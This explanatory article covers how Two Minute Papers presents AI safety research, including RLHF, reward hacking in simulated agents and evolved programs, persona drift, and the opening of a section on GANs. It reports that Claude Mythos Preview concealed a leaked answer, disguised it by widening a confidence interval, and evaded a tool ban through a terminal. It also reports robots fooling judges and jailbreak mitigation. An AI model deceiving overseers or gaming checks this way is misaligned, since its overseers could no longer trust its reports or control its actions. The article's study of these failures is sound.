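# How Two Minute Papers covers AI safety: human feedback, reward hacking and deepfakes

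## The channel and how often it discusses risk

Two Minute Papers is a YouTube channel about new research in artificial intelligence (AI) and computer graphics. Károly Zsolnai-Fehér, a graphics researcher who studied at the Vienna University of Technology, has run it since 2015. He recalls on his own page that it began as "a small experiment to share my excitement about cutting-edge research". The analytics firm vidIQ (2025) counted 1.69 million subscribers and about 155 million views as of 16 September 2025. Summify's *Two Minute Papers*, a page of machine-written episode summaries with entries up to 1 June 2026, lists 1.8 million subscribers.

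Zsolnai-Fehér's field is light transport, the simulation of how light travels through a scene, and the channel still leans towards simulation. Summify's incomplete list has 17 episodes from December 2025 to June 2026, and seven of them have titles about simulated fire, fluids, clothing or other physics. Papers like these seldom raise safety questions, so the number of episodes that discuss risk would be low even if he mentioned every danger that a paper posed.

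### How an episode works

Most episodes cover a single paper. Zsolnai-Fehér greets his "Fellow Scholars", shows the results within seconds, then explains the method and compares it with older ones. At some point he tells viewers to hold on to their papers. Episodes now run longer than the two minutes in the channel's name, and the 2022 episode on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, lasts nine minutes.

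He does look for faults in the systems he covers. In the Whisper episode (transcript on Hugging Face), he showed a chart where the system made more errors than its predecessors on clean recordings, then showed that it beat them on noisy ones. He then tried it on his own accent, and it garbled his name on the second attempt. In an episode on DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, he ran four experiments from his own field. In one, he gave it an unfinished rendering full of speckle, hoping for a clean picture, but it turned the speckle into something like gold powder.

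Faults of this kind lead him to what he calls the First Law of Papers. He tells viewers that research is a process, so they should look at "where we will be two more papers down the line". He then says "What a time to be alive!" and moves on to the sponsor's message. The law is a fair rule for weaknesses such as a blurry image or a misheard name, and it has mostly held up in the years since. It is a poorer guide to danger, because a harm that depends on a system's strength can grow as later papers make the system stronger.

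The sponsors come from the industry whose research he covers. The ten newest episodes in the Hugging Face transcript collection are all from 2022. Lambda, which rents out computing power, sponsored three of them. Anyscale (software for running AI across many machines), Runway (AI video editing) and Weights & Biases (tools for people who train models) sponsored two each, and the language-model company Cohere sponsored one. In the DALL-E 2 episode, he tied the advertisement to the subject, saying that viewers often ask when they will get to use such techniques and that with Runway they already can.

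Zsolnai-Fehér set out his rules for sponsors in a video of 1 January 2026. According to Summify's *We Just Turned Down Millions of Dollars. Here Is Why*, sponsors' messages come at the end, sponsors do not script or veto anything, and he once dismissed a large technology company over its demands. In the same video he said he had refused offers worth millions from private equity firms, which have been buying up YouTube channels. He has no employees, and his wife runs the business side.

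There is no evidence that sponsors have shaped what he tells viewers about risk. His own taste probably matters more, since a presenter who picks papers he admires will mostly show things that work. In a 2021 episode on simulated forests, also transcribed on Hugging Face, he said that the paper had received only 20 citations in two years and that he had started the series because so few people hear about work of this quality.

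### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a game, a simulation or the real world, receives a numerical score for what it does, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. The reward function is the rule that turns behaviour into a score. Designers have to write this rule or obtain it in some other way, and it rarely captures everything they want.

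Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well in a way that defeats the designers' purpose. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every gram of dust it picks up. It can earn unlimited points by repeatedly emptying its bag onto the floor and picking up the same dust. The robot is maximising the score its designers wrote down, and no part of it has malfunctioned.

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend, and also the name of the field that studies this problem. Reward hacking is one way alignment can fail.

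Misuse is harm done by people who use a working AI system for bad ends. When a fraudster clones a voice to empty someone's bank account, the system is already doing what he wants. Making it better at that would only help him, so the remedies have to come from elsewhere, such as limits on access, detection or the law.

### What a count would need

The best source for measuring how often Zsolnai-Fehér discusses risk is Whispering GPT's *two-minute-papers*, a public collection of machine transcripts of 737 episodes. Each row contains an episode's URL, title, description and transcript, along with a copy of the transcript split into timed segments. The newest episode, on Whisper, is from autumn 2022, so the collection ends at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, before AI risk became a regular subject in the news. According to Summify, he had published his 1,000th video about a paper by January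 2026, so the collection lacks more than 260 of them.

The transcripts are also full of errors. Zsolnai-Fehér's name appears as "Karojol Ney Fahir" and "Karo Jolna Ifehir", DALL-E 2 as "Dolly too", and the Fellow Scholars as "fellow scanners". A keyword search would therefore miss some episodes and return irrelevant ones. For example, "super intelligence" occurs several times in the Whisper transcript, but only because Zsolnai-Fehér joked that a system able to spell his name might be a superintelligence in the making, and then mentioned a podcast interview on the subject.

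A reliable count therefore requires someone to read the episodes and classify them by a consistent rule. Under one workable rule, an episode is "about a safety problem" if its main subject is a system that defeats its designers' purpose, the misuse of a system, or a remedy for either. An episode on another subject is classified as "in passing" if the host mentions such a harm at least once. Ordinary technical shortcomings do not count.

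Nobody appears to have published a count of this kind. Four complete transcripts were available, covering Whisper and DALL-E 2 from 2022, and the simulated forests and a method for making faces look older or younger from 2021. By the rule above, none of them is about a safety problem or mentions one in passing. Four episodes out of 737, not chosen at random, give a first impression but are not enough to estimate the share.

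Zsolnai-Fehér could easily have mentioned misuse in the episode on faces, *This AI Makes Celebrities Old…For a Price!*, because the method alters photographs of real people. The price in the title is a technical limitation. Before changing a person's age, the software must encode the photograph in its own internal map of faces. This encoding is only approximate, so the resulting pictures of Zsolnai-Fehér did not look like him. He invoked the First Law and invited viewers to try the public demo.

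The titles suggest the same thing as the transcripts, but they are weaker evidence. Of the ten newest in the collection, four are about generated images, video or 3D objects, and the rest are about robots, speech and the simulation of light. None mentions a safety problem. But one of these episodes, *NVIDIA's Amazing AI Clones Your Voice!*, could include a warning about impersonation that its title doesn't mention.

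The true share is above zero, since Zsolnai-Fehér has made episodes on agents that learn from human preferences, agents that exploit bugs in their simulators, and deepfakes.

### His general statements on AI risk

Zsolnai-Fehér lists two talks on his page that went beyond individual papers. In 2018 he spoke in Brussels at the European Political Strategy Centre, the European Commission's in-house think tank, to inform political decision makers about the state of the art in AI. A year later he gave a talk called "Beyond intelligence: how to make AI accountable" on the main stage of a NATO conference in Riga.

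Two of the channel's episodes from early 2026 deal directly with chatbots that misbehave. One of them, Two Minute Papers' *Anthropic Found Out Why AIs Go Insane* (2026), appeared on 12 February and has about 248,000 views, according to Summify (2026). It covers research on persona drift by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Over a long conversation, a chatbot can slide out of its role as a helpful assistant and become rude, flattering or willing to go along with dangerous requests. Some users cause this on purpose, but it also happens by itself, more often in conversations about writing or philosophy than about programming, and particularly when a user is distressed or asks the model about its own consciousness.

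The remedy adjusts the model's internal activity. The researchers measured that activity when the model behaved as an assistant and when it played another character, such as a pirate, then subtracted one from the other. The difference gives a direction, the "assistant axis", along which they can measure how assistant-like the model is at each step. They intervene only when this measurement falls below a set threshold, adding just enough of the assistant direction to bring it back up. This technique, called activation capping, roughly halved the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and changed benchmark scores by no more than about one per cent. A cruder version, which adds the assistant direction at every step, made the model worse and led it to refuse legitimate requests.

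Zsolnai-Fehér compared activation capping to the lane-keeping assistance in a modern car. He also described an "empathy trap", in which a model that tries to comfort a distressed user takes on the role of a close companion and may validate harmful thoughts. This safety research suits his format because it has a clear problem, a neat method and a good result. He overstated one finding, announcing "a universal grammar for AI personality" when the researchers had found a similar axis in three families of models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. With capping, about half of the jailbreaks that had worked before still worked.

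Two Minute Papers' *Anthropic's New AI Solves Problems…By Cheating* (2026) is more sombre. traeai's *Anthropic’s New AI Solves Problems…By Cheating* (2026) dates the video to 14 April, a week after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), a 245-page account of tests on Claude Mythos Preview. Only a few selected partners could use the model, and Zsolnai-Fehér began with his frustration that others could not check the claims, according to the summary Two Minute Papers' *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said it restricted access because the model can find and exploit software flaws without help. He reported that security researchers disagreed about how serious this was, and that some also saw good marketing ahead of a stock-market listing.

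Most of the episode is about cheating. In testing, the model had hidden that it had come across a leaked answer and had got around a ban on certain tools. Anthropic put the tool violations at fewer than one in a million cases and reported a fix in the later preview version, but admitted it might not have found every instance. "This is not a rogue AI," Zsolnai-Fehér told viewers. "This is a super efficient optimizer." He compared it to a huge lawnmower that will mow the lawn whether or not there are frogs in the grass. He repeated Anthropic's judgement that current risks are "low for now" and objected to news coverage full of red-eyed robots.

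The lawnmower comparison usefully corrects the idea that the model bears anyone ill will, but it is less reassuring than Zsolnai-Fehér may have intended. The lawnmower still kills the frogs, and alignment researchers have long worried about a similar case, in which a powerful system pursues its goal regardless of what is in the way. Zsolnai-Fehér seems to accept this. In the same episode, he argued that alignment gets too little investment compared with work on making models more capable, and he named Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI's alignment team to Anthropic, among the researchers who had been warning of this for years.

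Interviews with two of Google's most senior AI researchers followed on 25 May (Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind) and 1 June (Jeff Dean). Their titles on Summify mention "insane AI breakthroughs" and a millionfold leap in computing, but not risk. In July OpenAI disclosed that during an evaluation its models had hacked into Hugging Face, the company that hosts the transcript collection (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Summify's list stops seven weeks before that disclosure, and it is unclear whether Zsolnai-Fehér covered the incident.

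### How others regard the channel

AISafety.com, a website for people who want to learn about or enter the field, does not recommend the channel. Its list *Media channels* (2026), last updated on 11 March, has fourteen YouTube entries, including Robert Miles AI Safety and Rational Animations. It also includes AI Explained, which follows AI news in general, so a channel doesn't have to focus on safety to be listed. The omission may mean very little, since the maintainers invited readers to suggest additions when they announced their recommendations in *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*, and perhaps nobody has suggested Two Minute Papers.

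There also seems to be no published study or sustained criticism of how Zsolnai-Fehér handles risk. The closest thing to a complaint comes from a user of the discussion site Tildes, who recommended his video about the buyout offers in the thread *We just turned down millions of dollars. Here is why*. The user's "one small criticism" was that the coverage can sound too positive and enthusiastic even when there may be legitimate concerns about the organisation behind the research. The user did not mention dangers from the AI systems themselves, and called the channel a really good source for current computer science research.

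## Learning from human preferences

A robot that earns a point for every gram of dust goes wrong because somebody had to write down what counts as cleaning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to avoid that step. They showed people pairs of short clips of an agent, asked which one they preferred, and trained the agent on a reward inferred from the answers.

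Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which it is hard to write a reward function. The function would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows which readings indicate a well-scrambled egg. A rough approximation can lead to reward hacking. Engineers can sometimes demonstrate a task for the robot to copy, but a person can't demonstrate how to move a one-legged body. A person could score everything the agent does, but the agent may need thousands of hours of practice. They therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the person's preferences, and used its predictions to score the agent.

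Other researchers had already trained agents on human rankings in simpler settings. Some asked people to compare whole runs, which takes roughly ten times as long per comparison as short clips do.

### How the training works

The agent starts by acting at random in a simulation. The system cuts one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says that they can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair. Each answer takes three to five seconds on average. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and knew nothing about the algorithm.

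The reward model takes in what the agent observed and did at one moment and outputs a number, the predicted reward. Adding up these numbers over a clip gives the clip's total. If clip A has the total a and clip B has the total b, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is:

P(A preferred) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here exp(a) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. If the totals are 2 and 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, and dividing 7.39 by their sum, 10.11, gives about 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 also give 0.73, and equal totals give 0.5. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. Elo ratings in chess turn the gap between two players' ratings into an expected result in much the same way.

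Training then fits the reward model to people's actual choices. For each comparison, the system computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty, which raises the predicted reward for whatever the preferred clips have in common. One choice isn't enough to tell which instant of a clip the person liked, but hundreds of choices narrow it down.

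People also make mistakes, even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71 and caps the prediction at 0.95, however large the gap between totals. Without this assumption, one careless answer on an obvious pair could carry a very large penalty and distort the model.

The agent trains on the predicted rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning. While it trains, the system shows the person new clips of the agent's latest behaviour and uses their judgements to update the reward model. To choose which clips to show, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

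The judging continues throughout training, which is important. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. A reward model fitted only to early, clumsy play has no data about skilled play, so it has to extrapolate, and the agent will pursue the resulting scores whether or not they are right.

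### What the experiments found

Most of the tests used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated-robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the real reward function, though their training was less stable.

The researchers also replaced the human judge with a program that chose whichever clip had the higher true score. With 1,400 of the program's judgements, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because the reward model gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to a high score later, so the agent gets useful signals sooner. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human judges did better than the program, apparently because the researchers had told them to favour clips in which the robot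 stood upright.

Seven Atari games proved harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. Agents learned a good deal in most of them, but the agent with human judges never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, however, the agent with human judges beat one that the researchers had trained on the game's score with a standard algorithm. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

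Small differences in these results carry little weight. Each result with human judges comes from a single training run, while the curves for the program and for the true reward are averages of three or five runs. One of the authors was the judge on two of the robot tasks.

The method's real purpose is to teach behaviour that has no reward function. The researchers tried three examples, judging the clips themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned from roughly 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

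The robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during the backflip training, according to OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Learning from human preferences*. The 900 pairs of clips add up to between 30 and 60 minutes of footage, so the judge saw about 1% of what the robot did. The paper reports that under 1% of interactions received feedback across all the experiments.

OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends mostly on height, with smaller terms for backward movement and for effort in the joints. The robot trained on it does flip, but OpenAI found it "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on feedback. OpenAI was judging its own method on a single task, and one hour of feedback instead of two hours of coding is a small saving. More importantly, someone comparing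 clips only has to recognise a good backflip, whereas writing a reward function requires working out which measurements define one.

### The grasp that was not a grasp

OpenAI's announcement also reports that a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the judge to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

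The robot could deceive the judge without intending to. During training, a pose that only looked like a grasp presumably won a few comparisons, the reward model learned to score such poses highly, and the agent produced more of them. This is reward hacking, and the agent did it by exploiting a weakness in the judge's view of the scene.

The white lines improved that view but didn't change the agent's incentive. An agent trained this way learns to produce what people approve of when they watch a clip, which matches what they want only as far as they can tell the two apart. OpenAI acknowledged that the algorithm's performance is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. Depth is easy to make visible, but it is much harder to help someone judge a long legal argument or thousands of lines of code.

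### The safety motive and the channel

The researchers did this work for safety reasons. OpenAI began its announcement by saying that a slightly wrong goal "can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behavior", and DeepMind (2017) gave almost the same reason in its post. The Register also mentioned safety in its headline, *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), and compared the backflipping robot to a bendy lamp post in the article.

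The paper's introduction cites concerns about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems, but its abstract mentions no danger and focuses on teaching complex goals with less human oversight. A presenter who relied on the abstract and the backflip videos could explain the method accurately without mentioning why the researchers wanted it.

It is unknown whether Zsolnai-Fehér did so, since neither the title nor a transcript of his 2017 episode on the paper has been found. In April 2026 he cited warnings from the paper's second author, the alignment researcher Jan Leike, but that doesn't show what he said in the 2017 episode.

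*Should an AI Learn Like Humans?*, an episode from about a year after the paper (transcript on Hugging Face), gives some idea of how Zsolnai-Fehér covered research on learning agents at the time. He presented an experiment in which people and learning algorithms played the same video game without instructions. The researchers then disguised parts of the game, one at a time. In one version, deadly spikes looked like ice cream and shiny gold concealed an enemy. People found the disguised versions much harder, while most of the changes barely affected the algorithms. He explained clearly why the researchers changed only one thing at a time, and concluded that people are very good at reusing what they already know.

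He treated the result as a lesson about how fast people and machines learn. It also bears on human feedback. If it makes no difference to an agent whether an object looks like ice cream or spikes, the agent lacks the everyday knowledge that lets people guess what is good or harmful, and it has only its score to go by. A person comparing clips puts some of that knowledge into the score. The episode doesn't make this connection or mention any risk. But he was presenting research on human learning, so the omission is weak evidence of what he would have said about a paper motivated by safety.

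### From simulated robots to chatbots

The method is now a standard part of training language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Scott Emmons, who studies how the method can fail, said in the AXRP interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024) that ChatGPT and Meta's Llama models use it and that Anthropic uses variants. The judge now compares two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips, and the reward model gives each answer a score. The Bradley–Terry model is still used to turn the two scores into a probability, according to 2026 lecture slides from IRDTA, which runs deep learning courses.

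It is unclear whether Zsolnai-Fehér has made an episode about RLHF itself. The transcripts on Hugging Face stop in autumn 2022, and none of the ten newest covers a paper on human feedback. His February 2026 episode on persona drift comes close to the subject, because chatbots learn the helpful-assistant role they drift from partly through this kind of training.

Human feedback is also used alongside other training methods. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* lists it with instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be verified, such as mathematics problems. Preferences remain useful when answers can't be verified this way, such as when judging which of two explanations is clearer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data a "proxy signal", a stand-in for wishes that nobody can write down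 precisely.

The main known limit, which the robot hand ran into, is that judges may see only part of what a system does. Emmons and his colleagues analysed mathematically what can happen in that case. In "deceptive inflation", training favours behaviour that makes the system's work look better than it is, such as hiding error messages from the person who rates it. In "overjustification", a system that is doing good work wastes effort on making this visible to the judge. Collecting more comparisons won't fix either problem if the judges still see only part of what the system does.

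## Agents that exploit bugs and loopholes

Like a judge with a poor view, a carelessly written test or a bug in a physics simulator can let an agent score well without doing what its designers wanted. Zsolnai-Fehér made two episodes about agents that exploit such tests and bugs. He drew a lesson for designers in the first, from 2018, and simply enjoyed the agents' behavior in the second, from 2019.

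### Four experiments from digital evolution

The 2018 episode was probably out by early May. A reader commenting on Boing Boing's *AI finds solutions its creators didn't anticipate* (2018), published on 4 May, welcomed "our elbow-walking, claw-smashing, deceptive, algorithm-short-circuiting overlords", which lists the episode's four experiments in order. A machine-written summary, *4 Experiments Where the AI Outsmarted Its Creators!* (2026), describes what Zsolnai-Fehér told viewers.

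The experiments come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes by Lehman, Clune and colleagues. Digital evolution is related to reinforcement learning. A program creates a population of candidate designs, scores each with a rule called a fitness function, and copies the best with small random changes to make the next generation. The fitness function serves the same purpose as the reward function, and a badly chosen one causes the same problems.

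In the first experiment, Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after a leg or motor broke. They first used a simulator to search for gaits and build a library of them, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. For every combination, the search kept the fastest gait. The team assumed there would be no gait in which none of the feet ever touched the ground, but the search found that the robot could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

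According to the summary, Zsolnai-Fehér described the task as walking with as little foot contact as possible, and said the researchers expected normal walking with few steps. This makes the robot's behavior look more like cheating than it was, because the library had a slot for a gait without foot contact and the search found one.

In the second experiment, Ecarlat and colleagues wanted a wide variety of robot arm movements that would take a small box on a table to as many different places as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could pick the box up and even throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers open and lodged firmly between them. The arm could then carry the box to many different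 positions. The episode simplifies the task to picking up a cube but describes the trick accurately.

Sara Mitri and her colleagues used small wheeled robots to study how communication evolves. The robots scored points for finding food and avoiding poison. Large red lights marked both, and a robot could tell them apart only up close. Each robot also had a blue light. Under conditions that favoured altruism, the robots evolved to signal where the food was, for example by lighting up once they had reached it. When robots competed, some evolved to light up at the poison after their rivals had come to treat blue as a sign of food. In other competitive runs, the researchers expected the robots to keep their lights off. Some lit up at the food anyway, then drove behind it, where the others couldn't see them.

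Zsolnai-Fehér covered the cooperation and the false signals, and attributed the deception to a new reward for self-preservation. Lehman and colleagues instead attribute the change to competition between the robots. "Deceptive" describes the effect of the signals, since the robots ran on simple neural networks and nothing suggests they planned to mislead anyone.

The last experiment used GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code. It scores each repaired program by the number of tests the program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. The episode reports this case accurately.

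In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that candidate and all its competitors.

In their revised version of November 2019, Lehman and colleagues attribute only one of the episode's four cases, the sorting program, to a badly specified score. They list the gripper among cases where evolution exposes faults in software or hardware, and the elbow-walking and light-signalling robots among "legitimate solutions" that went beyond what the experimenters expected. So the episode's title fits all four experiments, but only the sorting program is plainly reward hacking. The gripper comes close because the arm undid a restriction that the researchers had imposed on purpose.

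### Loopholes and common sense

Zsolnai-Fehér concluded that if people formulate a problem carelessly, "the AI will try to use loopholes instead of common sense". He joked that anyone in a car chase who asks the car's AI to unload all unnecessary weight to go faster should prepare to be ejected.

The joke illustrates the alignment problem rather well. The car carries out a sensible-sounding instruction, and the passenger gets hurt because nobody specified that his safety matters more than speed.

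Near the end of their paper, Lehman and colleagues connect their cases of badly specified scores to what AI safety researchers call reward hacking and alignment. They present these cases as evidence of how hard it is to predict the behaviour an incentive will produce. They advise practitioners to be more sceptical of their own ability to write a robust fitness function and to look for loopholes as an adversary would. They consider this most important in safety-critical applications, where they also call for careful supervision.

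These remarks are a small part of a long paper written mainly to show biologists and others that digital evolution is creative. The episode summary contains no reference to AI safety research, but Zsolnai-Fehér did convey the central point.

His lesson gives less sense of how hard loopholes are to close, even for people who know they exist. In another of the paper's anecdotes, the computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

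### OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek

The 2019 episode *OpenAI Plays Hide and Seek…and Breaks The Game!* covers an experiment by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They wanted to know whether competition alone could drive agents to learn complicated skills. They were looking for emergent behaviour, which appears during training though nobody programmed or directly rewarded it.

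Each game takes place in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls and rooms. The arena contains one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

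After that, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker receives the opposite. Agents also receive −10 for straying too far outside the play area. They get no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

The agents trained by playing against each other and developed six strategies, one after another. The table lists the number of games Baker and colleagues report for each strategy alongside the figures from the episode.

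| Strategy | Games played, according to Baker and colleagues | Figure in the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run | From the start | "Pandemonium" for the first few million |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million | None |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 100 million | About 10 million after the shelters |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge and lock them | About 110 million | None |
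| Seekers "surf" on boxes | 380 million | None |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later, with no exact count | "A few hundred million" after box surfing |

Zsolnai-Fehér got the order of events right but misplaced two of the intervals. The seekers needed about 75 million games to learn to use ramps against the shelters, not 10 million, which is how long the hiders took to respond. The wait of a few hundred million games came before box surfing, but he put it afterwards. These mistakes don't affect the story much, although they make the seekers seem to learn faster than they did.

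He also told viewers that OpenAI designed the map so that hiders could succeed only by working together. In fact, the shared reward encourages teamwork, and some games have only one hider.

### Why the seekers could surf

Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps away, but the seekers could still climb a locked ramp. They learned to drag a box to the edge of the arena, walk up the locked ramp onto the box and ride the box to the shelter.

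Agents can ride boxes because the simulator lets them move by applying a force to themselves, even when they aren't touching the ground. An agent standing on a box can also grab it, so when the agent pushes itself forward, the box moves too. Zsolnai-Fehér explained this correctly and asked who in their right mind would have thought to check whether the agents were on the floor.

The hiders responded by locking every box during the preparation phase. Their average score kept falling after they learned this defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. The episode makes the defence sound stronger, with Zsolnai-Fehér imagining the hiders taunting the seekers that "there is not a single thing you can do about it".

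Box surfing exploited a mistake in the simulated physics, whereas the sorting program that returned an empty list exploited a test that measured the wrong thing. The seekers' reward measured exactly what the designers intended, which was whether the seekers could see the hiders. An agent can find an unintended way to earn a reward even when the reward measures the right thing.

Baker and colleagues count box surfing among their six strategies, as evidence that competition leads to complex skills. But in the paper's closing discussion, they list it with other "unwanted behaviors", such as hiders that fled the arena behind a shield of boxes. They call for research on preventing such exploits, and cite Lehman and colleagues and a 2016 paper on concrete problems in AI safety.

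OpenAI's announcement is more upbeat. It begins with the hope that competition between agents "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". Near the end, under the heading "Surprising behaviors", it presents the exploits as a difficulty in building simulated environments. It doesn't discuss what they might mean for safety.

The agents' skills were also narrower than the videos suggest. Baker and colleagues tested them on five new tasks, and on most of these they did only slightly better than agents without hide-and-seek training. Agents that had spent millions of games building shelters learned one of the tasks, building a shelter around a cylinder, slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch.

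Zsolnai-Fehér took the announcement's tone further and never mentioned safety or risk. He called the results "magnificent, amusing, weird" and the agents "resourceful little critters". He described two more exploits as part of the fun. In one, hiders threw a ramp out of the arena, and in the other, a seeker launched itself on top of the hiders. He ended by saying that his mission was to show "beautiful works that light a fire in people" and congratulating OpenAI.

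### Amusement or warning

Rational Animations, a channel that explains AI safety to a wide audience, treats the same kind of behaviour as a warning. Its video on specification gaming, narrated by Robert Miles, describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. Miles then uses the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object to show that human feedback can fail too.

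He concedes that flipping a block in a simulation isn't dangerous. But he worries that a badly specified goal could do serious harm in medicine or the stock market, and far more in a system as capable as a human and free to act on the internet. He warns that even a slightly wrong objective in such a system could be deadly, perhaps for civilisation as a whole.

There is a good case for Zsolnai-Fehér's approach. The behaviour is funny, and researchers had been sharing such stories for laughs long before Lehman and colleagues collected them. Viewers who enjoyed the box surfing will probably remember it and the correct explanation of the bug. He also avoided claiming more than the experiment could support, since a fault in a toy simulator is weak evidence of what a powerful system would do in the world. Some surprises are also welcome, because a robot that can walk on its elbows can still get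 home when its feet are broken.

The seekers found the bug because training reinforces whatever raises the score. The case for a warning is that this remains true when an agent controls something that matters. Someone who has seen only the funny version may think these are quirks that programmers can patch. Patching the simulator would have stopped the box surfing, but it wouldn't have helped the judge who was fooled by the robot hand.

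The weakest step in Rational Animations' argument is the one from a flipped block to the end of civilisation. Rational Animations leaves most of the reasoning for that step to later instalments, and the examples in this video aren't enough to support it. The more modest claim, that more capable systems would go on exploiting loopholes, has held up well. Zsolnai-Fehér could have made that claim in one sentence in 2019, much as he had done with the car a year earlier.

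### The elbow-walking robot returns

He did make it in April 2026, when Two Minute Papers covered the cheating by Claude Mythos Preview. This is the only episode found from 2023 to 2026 on reward hacking in language models, so any judgement about a change of tone rests on it.

According to the episode, the model reasoned that repeating the leaked answer exactly would look suspicious, so it widened its confidence interval, the range it gave as likely to contain the true value. To get around the ban on certain tools, it looked for a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer, and ran its own scripts there. Earlier versions of the model then tried to hide what they had done. Zsolnai-Fehér compared all this to the robot that walked on its elbows.

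His tone had changed. In 2019 he cheered when a seeker broke the game, and in 2026 he cited similar behaviour to argue that alignment researchers had been right to ask for more investment. He still joked and still reassured viewers that the system bore no ill will. The sources probably explain part of the change. OpenAI had presented hide-and-seek as a step towards intelligent behaviour, while Anthropic's system card reported the model's misconduct in detail. The stakes were also higher, since some companies were already using the model.

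The comparison with the elbow-walking robot makes the model's behaviour sound more innocent than it was. Unlike the robot, which broke no rule and concealed nothing, the model used tools it knew were off limits and disguised the source of an answer. *Anthropic's Mythos AI*, a blog post based on the episode, repeats the comparison but also calls the widened interval "calculated deception".

In a closer parallel from Lehman and colleagues' collection, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received the inputs he always used in the test. Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal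 ones, but the organisms evolved to use their speed-enhancing abilities only some of the time, so some still passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

Selection against visible speed was enough for Ofria's organisms to evolve hidden speed, without any awareness that they were being tested. Developers who penalise a language model only for the cheating they can see may similarly end up with hidden cheating.

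## Deepfakes and other misuse

In the hide-and-seek episode, Zsolnai-Fehér remarked that the contest between the two teams resembled a generative adversarial network, or GAN. GANs, which made many of the synthetic faces he showed viewers around 2019, also learn through competition. One network, the generator, makes images, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, whereas OpenAI's researchers had to stop their robot hand from fooling its judge.

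### How the two networks train each other

The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, which at first is noise. The discriminator takes a mixture of these images and real photographs and estimates the probability that each one is real.

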